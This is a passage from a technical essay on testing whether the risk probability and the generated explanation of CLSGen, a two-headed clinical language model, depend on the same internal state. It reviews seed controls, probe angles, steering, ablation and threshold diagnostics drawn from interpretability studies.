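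These figures don't show that the answer and the explanation used different internal information, because the accuracies alone nearly determine the alignment rate. If the explanations are right 99.5 per cent of the time and the answers 50 per cent, alignment must be between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, however closely the outputs are connected. A task on which both outputs make a fair number of errors would be a better test.

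The decision tree with reasoning comes close to such a test, since both outputs were wrong about 16 per cent of the time. They matched in 99.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 73.5 per cent expected from unrelated errors, which gives an error consistency of 0.98. Alignment averaged 99.9 per cent across the five models. Compared with plain joint training, reasoning raised the accuracy of the answers from 48 to 80 per cent but lowered that of the explanations from an average of 98.5 per cent to 80 per cent. The outputs became alike partly because the explanations now contained the mistakes in the reasoning.

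Cahlik and colleagues traced these mistakes in another model, Llama 3 8B. The compact reasoning was right about the first decision in 99.5 per cent of cases, but about the seventh in only 74.5 per cent. The explanations matched the reasoning on every decision, including the wrong ones.

This suggested that the model was copying from the reasoning. To test this, Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped intermediate decisions and final classes in the reasoning that Llama 3 8B had written, then let the model continue from the altered text. Almost all of the changes appeared in the explanations and the answers, though they give no exact figure. Because they flipped the final classes too, the answers may have repeated the final class without using the steps before it. Still, the test shows that both outputs depended on the reasoning, which no alignment score could have shown.

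The shared source in this experiment is text that the model reads before it writes either output. CLSGen has nothing comparable, since its head produces a probability before the model starts writing the explanation. The experiment therefore can't show whether CLSGen's head and text rely on the same hidden state.

### Pairing the head of one run with the text of another

No published check of CLSGen includes the control that would separate most of these explanations. An investigator would train the whole system twice, with the same notes, gold labels and explanations but a different random seed, which changes the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each run then produces its own probabilities and stated labels for the same test notes, and the investigator compares every head with every text:

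| | Text from run 1 | Text from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Head from run 1** | Same run | Different runs |
| **Head from run 2** | Different runs | Same run |

A head and a text from different runs respond to the same notes and have learned from the same labels, but they don't share adapters or hidden states. Their agreement is therefore a baseline that includes everything except the effect of coming from the same run. That effect is estimated by the average agreement for same-run pairs minus the average for different-run pairs. Each head and each text has the same weight in both averages, so a run with an unusually accurate head doesn't distort the comparison much.

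The investigator should choose the training pass for each run by the accuracy of its outputs alone. Yoon and colleagues' rule favors passes with high agreement within a run, which would raise agreement for same-run pairs but not for pairs from different runs. Two runs are too few to show how much the difference varies. Five runs would give 5 same-run pairs and 20 pairs from different runs. Yoon and colleagues needed about five days on four GPUs to train on the discharge notes but four hours on CliniFact, so five runs on CliniFact would take less than a day.

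The closest precedent is Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, which tested whether models can report on their own knowledge of grammar. They measured to which of two sentences each model assigned the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. They compared one model's answers with another model's probabilities for every pairing of 21 models, some of which differed only in their random seed. To keep easy items from producing agreement between all the models, they analysed only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed.

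Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of a very different model, but only about as well as those of a model trained from another seed. Once they allowed for how similar two models' probabilities were, they found no extra agreement when both measurements came from the same model. Without the seed variants, the better match within a model could have looked like evidence that the model had access to its own probabilities. They make this criticism of an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, because the other models may have been too different.

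CLSGen could give a different result because its developers trained the classification head and text generation together, whereas Song and colleagues used existing models unchanged. Evidence on how much separate training runs agree is also mixed. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares models trained from scratch with different seeds and finds that their multiple-choice answers agree with a kappa of about 0.5. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two fine-tuned models that are both 60 per cent accurate but make the same prediction in only 20 per cent of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those accuracies with two classes. Neither figure can replace the missing baseline, because agreement between runs depends on the task.

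Another control needs no second run of CLSGen. Yoon and colleagues trained a much smaller neural network on the discharge notes for comparison, and its AUROC at 30 days was 0.858, almost identical to the head's 0.859. An investigator could calculate AUROC-Alignment between CLSGen's stated labels and the probabilities from this network, which shares no weights with CLSGen. A value near 0.98 would mean that the small network predicts those labels as well as the head does, without access to the language model's hidden states. A much lower value would be harder to interpret, since the small network may have learned different cues. The comparison would not be fair on CliniFact, where the small network's AUROC was only 0.853, against 0.946 for the head.

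Suppose the full control gave a kappa of 0.61 within runs and 0.59 between them. Almost all of the agreement would then arise without a shared hidden state, so the published figure would not be evidence for one. The head and the text might still use the same state in each run, because both runs start from the same model and could learn much the same features. If the kappa between runs were only 0.30, about half of the agreement would depend on something particular to a run. That would support Yoon and colleagues' interpretation, but the cause could be the adapters' effect on many tokens rather than the single hidden state that the head reads.

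## What would show that both outputs depend on the same internal state?

Retraining CLSGen with other seeds could show that some of the agreement is specific to one training run, but it would not show which part of the model produces the agreement. Finding that part requires changing something inside the model and measuring both outputs. It also helps to define the claim first, because "shared representation" can mean at least four things.

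| Meaning | Claim | True by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Common layers | The same weights process the note for both outputs | Yes |
| Common information | One hidden state is enough to predict both verdicts | For the head's verdict only |
| Common direction | Both verdicts depend on the same combination of the numbers in that state | No |
| Common cause | Changing the part of a state that carries the verdict changes both outputs | No |

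In CLSGen, the classification head and the text output use the same network, so they share layers. Yoon and colleagues write that the two training errors "jointly shape the shared representations", which is certainly true in the sense that the layers are shared.

The high AUROC-Alignment also means that the one hidden state behind the head's probability contains enough information to predict most of the stated labels. But a hidden state that summarized the patient's condition well would contain this information whether or not the model used that state to write the label.

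A doctor who wants the paragraph to explain the number cares whether the two have a common cause. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets a similar requirement, called grounding, that changing a model's internal state must change its report about that state. This requirement is not enough for a two-headed model, because both outputs start from the same note. Changing the note's words, or the lowest-layer states that encode them, can change both outputs, and the same would be true of two unrelated models. A common cause is interesting only if it is something like a verdict that the model has already formed from the note.

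### How a verdict could reach both outputs

If CLSGen's classification head reads the top layer, which is layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the state it reads can affect the text only through the first word of the explanation. When the model processes that word and every later one, layer 32 attends to layer 31's outputs for the input tokens, layer 31 attends to layer 30's, and so on, but no layer attends to layer 32's outputs. Under greedy decoding, an investigator could therefore alter the top-layer state enough to move the head's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the text would be identical as long as the first word stayed the same. This result would follow from the architecture alone and would not be evidence of what the model had learned.

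A common cause of both outputs must therefore be in a lower layer at that token or in the states of other tokens. For example, a state at layer 16 of the last input token can affect the classification head through the 16 layers above it, and can affect the text when later tokens attend to it. The model can also generate the label without using that token, because the label tokens can attend directly to the part of the note that mentions metastatic cancer.

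There are two exceptions. The first is a model that writes its label immediately, such as the meme classifier by Mei and colleagues. Its top-layer state can determine both outputs, although the two heads may use it differently. The second is a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies Ouro, whose 48 layers run four times. The last layer's output feeds the first layer of the next loop, so top-layer states from the first three loops can influence later words.

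Choosing which layer to test by probe accuracy can mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision transformer that counts objects, taking its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but changing those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, even though a probe could recover the count only poorly.

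### What angles between directions can and cannot show

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states in words. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. That is close to the cosine between two random directions, which is typically about 0.017 in absolute value in this model's 3,584-dimensional hidden states.

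A single pair of directions could miss a broader overlap, so Miao and Ungar also found ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, and removed them from the hidden states. A new probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 per cent of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 per cent without the confidence directions. To check the method, they also removed each quantity's own ten directions, which left its probe with almost no explanatory power. This is better evidence of separation than the cosine between one pair of directions, though it concerns stated confidence, which is a different output from a stated label.

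The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions by subtracting average hidden states, for example the average for low stated confidence from the average for high. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. CLSGen's head outputs its probability before the model writes an explanation, so an angle measured then might differ from the angle when the model writes its label.

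*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compares two probes, a setup closer to a two-headed model. One probe predicted the correct option, much as a classification head is trained to do, and the other predicted the option the model would choose. Each probe has one direction per option, so the paper compares the two sets of directions by their mean principal angle, which extends the ordinary angle between two directions to sets. The angle was between 60 and 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 in the later ones, where random sets would give about 88.7.

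By that measure, the two probes had almost nothing in common in the later layers. But Park and colleagues also measured how similarly the two sets of directions arranged the hidden states, on a scale where random sets score at most about 0.2 and identical arrangements score 1. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.8 in all the layers they measured, so the later-layer probes that looked unrelated by the first measure looked moderately related by this one.

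The two measures can conflict because the numbers in a hidden state are correlated. Suppose two of those numbers are always equal, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The probes' directions are perpendicular, yet their outputs are identical on every note. If **w** and **v** are the two directions and Σ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in the hidden state, the correlation between the probes' outputs is

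**w**ᵀΣ**v** / √(**w**ᵀΣ**w** · **v**ᵀΣ**v**)

The correlation of the outputs equals the cosine of the angle only in special cases, such as when all the numbers vary equally and independently, so an investigator should report the correlation alongside any angle.

Noise in the probes also lowers the cosine between their directions. Kirin trained probes to rank candidate answers on the first and fourth loops of Ouro. The cosine between the two probes' directions was only 0.55 at layer 16 and 0.54 at layer 24. Even so, the fourth-loop probe's accuracy on the first loop was within 0.02 of the first-loop probe's. The first-loop probe was probably a poor estimate of nearly the same direction.

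Angles can still be informative when considered alongside behaviour. Across eight sets of questions, Park and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's outputs disagreed with its knowledge probe more often where the principal angle was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.62, which could be due to chance with only eight sets. Even the stronger correlation does not show that the angle causes the disagreement, because harder questions could increase both.

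### What happens when researchers push a hidden state

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model runs. If a direction predicts a verdict only because it correlates with the verdict's cause, steering along it should not change the verdict.

The setting most like CLSGen is one in which the model explains its answer before giving it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models four tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe predicted each model's eventual answer from its internal state at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the internal states evidently contained a lot of information about most answers before the models wrote any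 reasoning. AUROC was lowest on logical deduction, from 0.69 to 0.88, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states and counted how often the answer changed. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. Adding the probe's direction changed more answers than the control did in every combination, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Sometimes the model generated a false claim to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

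Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about a common cause. First, the shifts were very large, from 2 to 20 times the distance between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state. At these sizes, random vectors also changed up to about half of the answers, as guessing would. Second, many of the changes came with faulty reasoning. In a sample of 200 altered replies, a judge model classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them. Third, Cox and colleagues applied the shift at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer. They acknowledge that this may have pushed the model directly towards an answer word, without changing any verdict formed earlier.

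In a similar experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors, even on the one task where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. On that task, the probe could predict the answer well from a direction that did not control it.

Changing the answer format can distinguish a model's verdict from its preference for a particular word. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models in several formats whether a proposed answer was correct. They found a direction in the models' internal states using the Yes/No format and added it three quarters of the way up the network at seven doses, where a dose of 1 was one standard deviation of the states' natural variation along that direction. They then measured the logit for the "correct" reply minus the logit for the "incorrect"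 one.

| Format | Change in logit difference per unit of dose | Same, for a direction fitted to shuffled labels | Rise in "correct" verdicts from dose −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes = correct | 2.39 | 0.002 | 9.3 points |
| A = correct, B = incorrect | 1.30 | 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| B = correct, A = incorrect | 0.46 | 0.005 | 2.7 points |

Swapping the letters would have turned 1.30 into −1.30 if the direction only made the letter A more likely, and would have made no difference if the direction affected only the judgment. The actual result was between these two. Assuming that the two effects add, about 0.88 of the change came from the judgment and 0.42 from a preference for A. Halfway up the network, the figures for the two letter formats were 0.61 and 0.49, so nearly all of the effect there came from the judgment. Nine tenths of the way up, the effect in the swapped format was slightly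 negative. The middle layers are therefore the most promising place to look for a verdict that doesn't depend on the words used to state it.

A change of nearly 5 logits across the full range of doses altered fewer than one verdict in ten (last column of the table), because most verdicts were far from the boundary. An experiment that counted only changed labels would have missed most of the effect.

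Jang and colleagues' results give another reason to distrust angles. About half of the squared length of their original direction lay in a small set of directions, typically eight, that depended on how the model had to express its judgment. Removing that part turns the direction by about 45 degrees. On Yes/No questions, the old and new directions predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.818. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the old direction's AUROC fell to 0.650, while the new one's was 0.802. A classification head trained with one prompt could similarly depend on details of that prompt.

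### Random directions are not the only control

A direction can outperform random directions without being specific to the quantity it was meant to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) fitted probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models and asked the models to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Steering along a probe moved the matching rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average.

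For two of the models, they also tried 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only 4 of 8 cases. Without steering, a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. For the discharge notes, a similar comparison would use a direction that predicts something else about the patient, such as age or length of stay. If steering along that direction changed both outputs as much as the head's direction did, the result would indicate a general sensitivity to steering rather than a shared prediction about death.

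The result also depended on where the probe was applied. Where the association was positive and significant, the probe explained on average 13.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings when applied at the start of the model's answer, but 2.0 per cent when applied to the reply before the question. CLSGen's head also uses a state from before the explanation, so a weak association at that point would not rule out a stronger one later in the text.

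A sufficiently flexible head can work out a verdict from raw facts in the hidden state, so its success does not show that the model had already formed one. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019. The investigator trains the same kind of head on arbitrary labels and compares its accuracy with that on the real task. For the discharge notes, one could randomly assign "1" or "0" to each main diagnosis, so that all patients with heart failure get the same meaningless label. If a head with 2,048 hidden units learned these labels as easily as it learned to predict death, its success at predicting death would be weak evidence that the model had already formed a verdict.

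A control's score can also differ from theoretical chance. One of Kirin's probes picked the best candidate answer 40 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for random choice. A probe trained on shuffled labels in the same layer and loop reached 35 per cent. Kirin fitted only one shuffled probe there, but the result suggests that the first probe's true advantage was closer to 5 percentage points than 12.

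### Removing part of a state

Steering shows that a direction can change an output, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. Ablation tests this reliance by removing the direction or the information it carries. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a form of ablation called amnesic probing, in which the investigator removes the information that a probe uses and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. They found that a property could be easy to decode and still matter little to the model's task.

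Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how removing parts of a model's hidden state affected a probe and the model's answer at the same time. Their experiment is the closest to the test a two-headed model needs. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to give false answers to true-or-false questions, and used a probe for truth. They split each hidden state into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly the logit difference between "True" and "False" responded to each.

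The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority. Tiwari and colleagues then removed equal numbers of features from three groups.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) | 0.05 |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 0.24 |
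| Random | 1% | – |

The features that moved the probe most had little effect on the answer, and those that changed the answer hardly moved the probe. Reading the probe directly would therefore have given the wrong impression of which features controlled the answer. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, and in a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" while only 4 changed the other way. General disruption of the model would have produced a more even mix.

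The comparison with random features is weaker evidence than it appears, because most randomly chosen features are inactive on any given statement and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would remove a random part of the state that is the same size as the part being tested. The difference between the other two groups also shrank, to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

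Park and colleagues increased agreement without finding a common cause. They calculated the knowledge probe's prediction, then altered the hidden state so that the probe for the model's own choice gave matching values. Agreement between the knowledge probe and Llama's answers rose by up to 22.2 percentage points, from 53.7 to 75.9 per cent on arithmetic questions. This is good evidence that the altered directions influence the answer. But the researchers' calculation created the link between knowledge and answer, so the result doesn't show that the unaltered model had one.

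### Why steering can fail

Kirin tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction to make Ouro answer more questions correctly, several of them based on probes for correct answers. None consistently raised the success rate. With the most elaborate, an adapter trained with rewards, Ouro got 47.9 per cent of answers right on 12 test tasks, compared with 45.8 per cent with a random direction and 43.8 per cent without steering.

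This counts only weakly against the probes. Most of the tests used 6 to 12 tasks, and Kirin suggests that the shifts may have been too small. The target was also unusually demanding, because a direction that marks an answer as likely to be correct doesn't contain instructions for solving the problem. A verdict such as "death" is simpler to change. However, the shifts at the last prompt token affected the output for only about 32 tokens, and CLSGen's replies can run to 384, so a weak shift could fade before the model reaches the label.

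Failure to change an output is also uninformative if the output can't move any further in the direction being tested. In one of the steering experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model's rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the experiment could detect only an increase. The first steering doses were also small, at most 8.6 per cent of the typical length of the hidden state. In the 30-day task, CLSGen's text predicts death for only about 1 per cent of the notes, so steering towards survival could change very few labels.

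An accurate probe does not guarantee that interventions can control the model's behavior. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes earlier work on clinical triage in which a probe detected hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on them. It also points out that features can overlap within a hidden state, so steering one inevitably changes others.

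### A test for a two-headed model

No published study of CLSGen includes such an intervention, but the existing experiments suggest how to design one. The investigator needs access to the model's weights, which anyone who trains such a system has.

An investigator can start by swapping the model's whole state at one token and layer. While the model processes a note with a low predicted risk, the investigator replaces its state at the last input token, in one middle layer, with the state from a high-risk note. The investigator then records both outputs and repeats the test for other layers and pairs of notes. The head's probability should rise, especially when the swap is close to the layer that the head reads. If the text never changes, whichever layer is swapped, it does not depend importantly on the state at that token, and there is no point in searching for a direction there. *Causal Tongue-Tie*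 (2026) uses a more precise swap, transferring a single coordinate of the state between two prompts that differ only in which of two events is the cause. For the discharge notes, the equivalent would be two copies of a note that differ in one sentence about cancer.

The test requires finding the direction on which the head depends, called the gradient. A small shift of the internal state in this direction raises the head's score fastest. Training software already computes gradients, and they account for all the layers between the shifted state and the head. Comparing the average states of notes labelled "death" and "alive" can't separate the two outputs well, although it would be simpler. The head and the text flag many of the same notes, so the averages would give similar directions even if the model reached the two verdicts separately.

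**Shift the state at several doses.** Seven doses between −2 and +2 standard deviations would cover the natural range. The shift should apply only at the last input token, so that it can't act directly on the label. At each dose, record three things:

- the head's score *z* before the sigmoid, because probabilities near zero hide changes
- the label margin, with the original explanation held fixed
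- the label after the model writes a new explanation

Keeping the explanation fixed shows whether the label depends directly on the shifted state. If the model writes a new explanation, the result also includes any effect that passes through the words. When Cahlik and colleagues changed decisions in a model's written reasoning, for example, the changes carried over to its answers.

The investigator should repeat the experiment with control directions, including at least 20 random directions of the same length, a direction fitted to shuffled labels and one for an unrelated property such as age. If the tested direction is no better than a random one, it has a 1 in 21 chance of having a larger effect than all 20 random directions. The investigator should also check that the replies remain readable.

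An experimenter can also repeat the test starting from the text output. They would find the direction that raises the label margin fastest at the same token and layer, shift the state along it, and check whether the head's score changes.

For small shifts, the two halves of the experiment should give the same answer. Let θ be the angle between the two gradients for a given note. Moving along the head's direction changes the label margin cos θ times as much as moving the same distance along the text's own direction. The same ratio applies to the head's score when moving along the text's direction instead of the head's. A cosine of 0.3 means that each output responds to the other's direction 30 per cent as strongly as to its own. Two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. This angle is more meaningful than the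 angle between two probes because gradients measure the effect of a change, while probes measure correlation. If the two halves give very different results, the shifts are probably too large for this calculation, and the investigator should trust only the smaller ones.

The possible results have different meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both outputs move towards "death", in proportion to the dose and well beyond all controls, from either side | The state contains a common cause of both verdicts |
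| Each direction moves only its own output, although swapping the whole state changes both | The outputs use different parts of the state |
| Only the head moves, even when the whole state is swapped | The text takes its verdict from other tokens |
| The label changes only after a new explanation | The state affects the label through the words of the explanation |
| Random or unrelated directions move both outputs just as much | The shift disrupts the model generally |

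The third result would not rule out a common cause elsewhere, so the investigator would need to repeat the experiment on the states of the note's own tokens. Those results would be harder to interpret, because altering the states for the words "metastatic cancer" is much like editing the note. Both outputs should change even if the model never forms a single judgment that they both depend on.

An investigator could test whether both outputs depend on a shared verdict by removing variation in the part of the internal state thought to carry it. If the model combines evidence such as cancer, kidney failure and old age into one verdict, all three facts should affect both outputs through that part. The investigator could fix it at its average value for every note, then edit each fact in turn. The edits should lose most of their effect on both the classification head and the label stated in text.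 If they still changed the stated label as much as before, the text would be using the evidence by another route, even if steering had moved both outputs together.

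## When the probability and the stated label disagree, where did they part?

A doctor who reads "0:alive" beside a 0.7 probability of death needs to know which output to distrust, and that depends on where the two diverged. An investigator can often find this point without altering the model by comparing a probe, the label margin and the stated answer on the same cases. If the margin separates the positive cases from the negative ones but the stated labels don't, the output scores contained the information and it was lost when the program turned them into a word. Villuri and colleagues made this comparison for the small Qwen3 model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions.

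### The logic questions and their controls

Each question lists premises, gives a candidate conclusion and asks whether the conclusion follows. The 600 valid conclusions come from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. For each valid conclusion, a language model wrote an invalid version by making a single change to its meaning, usually by negating it.

Villuri and colleagues tested the probe on each of the 30 structures after training it on the other 29, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the conclusion of each proof. They also chose the layer using only the training structures. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on every structure.

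The wording of the conclusion could still give the answer away, because a negated sentence may sound wrong to someone who has never seen the premises. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues tried classifiers with less to go on:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state, with the right premises | 0.962 |
| Hidden state, with premises from another question | 0.828 |
| Hidden state, with no premises | 0.817 |
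| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| A separate text encoder | 0.642 |

Much of the probe's success evidently comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds. The best evidence that the hidden state also reflects the logic is the probe's performance on conclusions with two roles swapped, as when "the nurse called the surgeon" becomes "the surgeon called the nurse". Both sentences use the same words and are equally plausible. The probe scored 0.915 on these conclusions with the premises and only 0.592 without them, though there were just 46 of them.

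### Three ways to lose a verdict

When the stated answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the AUROC of the probe and of the label margin to choose between three diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Probe | Label margin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | Move the threshold |
| The output direction misses the information | High | Near 0.5 | Read the hidden states |
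| There is no information to read | Low | Low | None that only reads the same states differently |

Greedy decoding picks YES whenever the label margin *m* is above zero. How far the threshold is out of place can be expressed as

offset = mean of *m* / standard deviation of *m*

With equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions, the offset should be near zero. In the small model it was +4.6, yet the margin still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones most of the time (AUROC 0.887), so the main fault was the threshold. The output direction also missed some information about validity, since the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher (95 per cent interval 0.057 to 0.096). This gap shrank to about 0.01 in the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions.

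A second task shows that the method can also give a negative result. An ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position is the right answer to another question, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. The small model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no verdict to recover, at least by a linear probe. With two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704. This gap is larger than the one on the logic questions, so a misaligned output direction is not always a minor fault.

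In a two-headed model, the classification head can be used instead of the probe. If the head and the label margin both rank the patients well but "death" rarely appears in the text, the text's threshold is probably the cause of the disagreement. The threshold is probably not the main problem in CLSGen, because its head and text differed at 30 days mainly in which patients they flagged rather than how many.

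### What moving the threshold can repair

Villuri and colleagues raised the small model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent with a single new threshold, which they fitted on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same result without labelled examples, because it requires only knowing that half the answers are YES. The equivalent for the discharge notes would be a threshold at which the text predicts death for about 4 per cent of patients.

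The new threshold leaves the ranking unchanged, and the ranking limits how much it can repair. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. An AUROC of 0.887 gives 80 per cent and one of 0.964 gives 90 per cent, very close to the measured 81.0 for the margin and 89.8 for the probe. Of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe, then, the threshold accounts for about 31 and the output direction for about 9.

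Worked examples had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. With four solved questions in the prompt, the model got 81.4 per cent right. Its offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mostly moved the model's margins to either side of zero, rather than teaching it logic.

The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, and was close to chance once the offset passed about two standard deviations. A threshold fitted to one wording gave only 63 to 75 per cent accuracy on wordings whose offset differed by that much. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to refit the threshold.

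### Two failures that no threshold repairs

The 8-billion-parameter model had a well-placed threshold but scored 84.8 per cent when it wrote its answers freely, compared with 93.2 per cent for the model half its size. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO. It was right in 93.7 per cent of the others, and choosing the answer from the label margin gave 94.2 per cent on the full set. So the label margin usually favoured the correct answer even when the reply didn't state one. In a comparison with a classification head, these 113 cases would count as missing labels or as disagreements, depending on the parsing rule.

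Arbitrary labels can reverse the model's ranking. When the prompt told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the AUROC of the margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. Chance is 0.5, so a score of 0.03 means the margin still separated the two classes almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse, as if the model had attached each letter to the wrong verdict. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50 per cent, because a threshold can't reverse a ranking.

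In a two-headed model, such a reversal would give an AUROC-Alignment near zero and, with balanced classes, a strongly negative kappa. These values would mean that the two outputs are closely related but the labels are reversed, which is easy to fix. Including a meaningful word in each label, as in CLSGen's "1:death", should make this fault less likely.

### Reasoning can change the verdict

The probability and the stated label can also disagree because the model writes an explanation after the head has produced its probability. When Villuri and colleagues let the small model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it answered, it got 90.2 per cent of the questions right. A better threshold on the original margin could reach only about 81 per cent, so the reasoning must have done more than move the threshold. They do not establish how.

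A head that read the hidden state before the reasoning began would not benefit from that reasoning. The probe's accuracy without reasoning was 89.8 per cent, close to that of the reasoned answers, but two sets of verdicts with those accuracies could still disagree on 0.4 to 20 per cent of the questions. In some of those disagreements, the reasoning would have corrected an early mistake.

Reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. Qwen3-4B reached the right final answer in 27.9 per cent of these problems in its ordinary mode, but in only 1.2 per cent when it wrote long reasoning first. Its accuracy on problems without a planted error also fell, from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent. An investigator should therefore count how often the early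 and late verdicts each match the gold label in the cases where they disagree, rather than prefer either automatically.

### Do models know more than they say?

Results like these are part of a wider dispute over whether language models contain correct answers that they fail to state. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that they do, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct, which improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of trivia question where the model did not consistently favor the right answer.

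In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collected many correct and incorrect answers to each question and defined knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model has "hidden knowledge" if some score computed from its hidden states ranks the answers better than every score based on its output probabilities.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability. Its output probabilities ranked only 3 of 8 pairs correctly. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True", 5 pairs were ranked correctly, and the probe ranked all 8 correctly.

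Over about 1,700 questions, the probe's score was on average 40 per cent higher than the best score from the output probabilities, though the difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Villuri and colleagues reply that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores but hidden by a badly placed threshold. That is convincing for their logic questions, but it can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues measured only the order of the answers to each question, and a threshold doesn't change that order because it shifts every answer by the same amount. The tasks also differ, since a YES or NO depends on one comparison, while a manufacturer's name must score higher than every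 other name the model might write. I think both findings can be right for their own kind of question, and a label such as "0:alive" or "1:death" is much closer to YES or NO.

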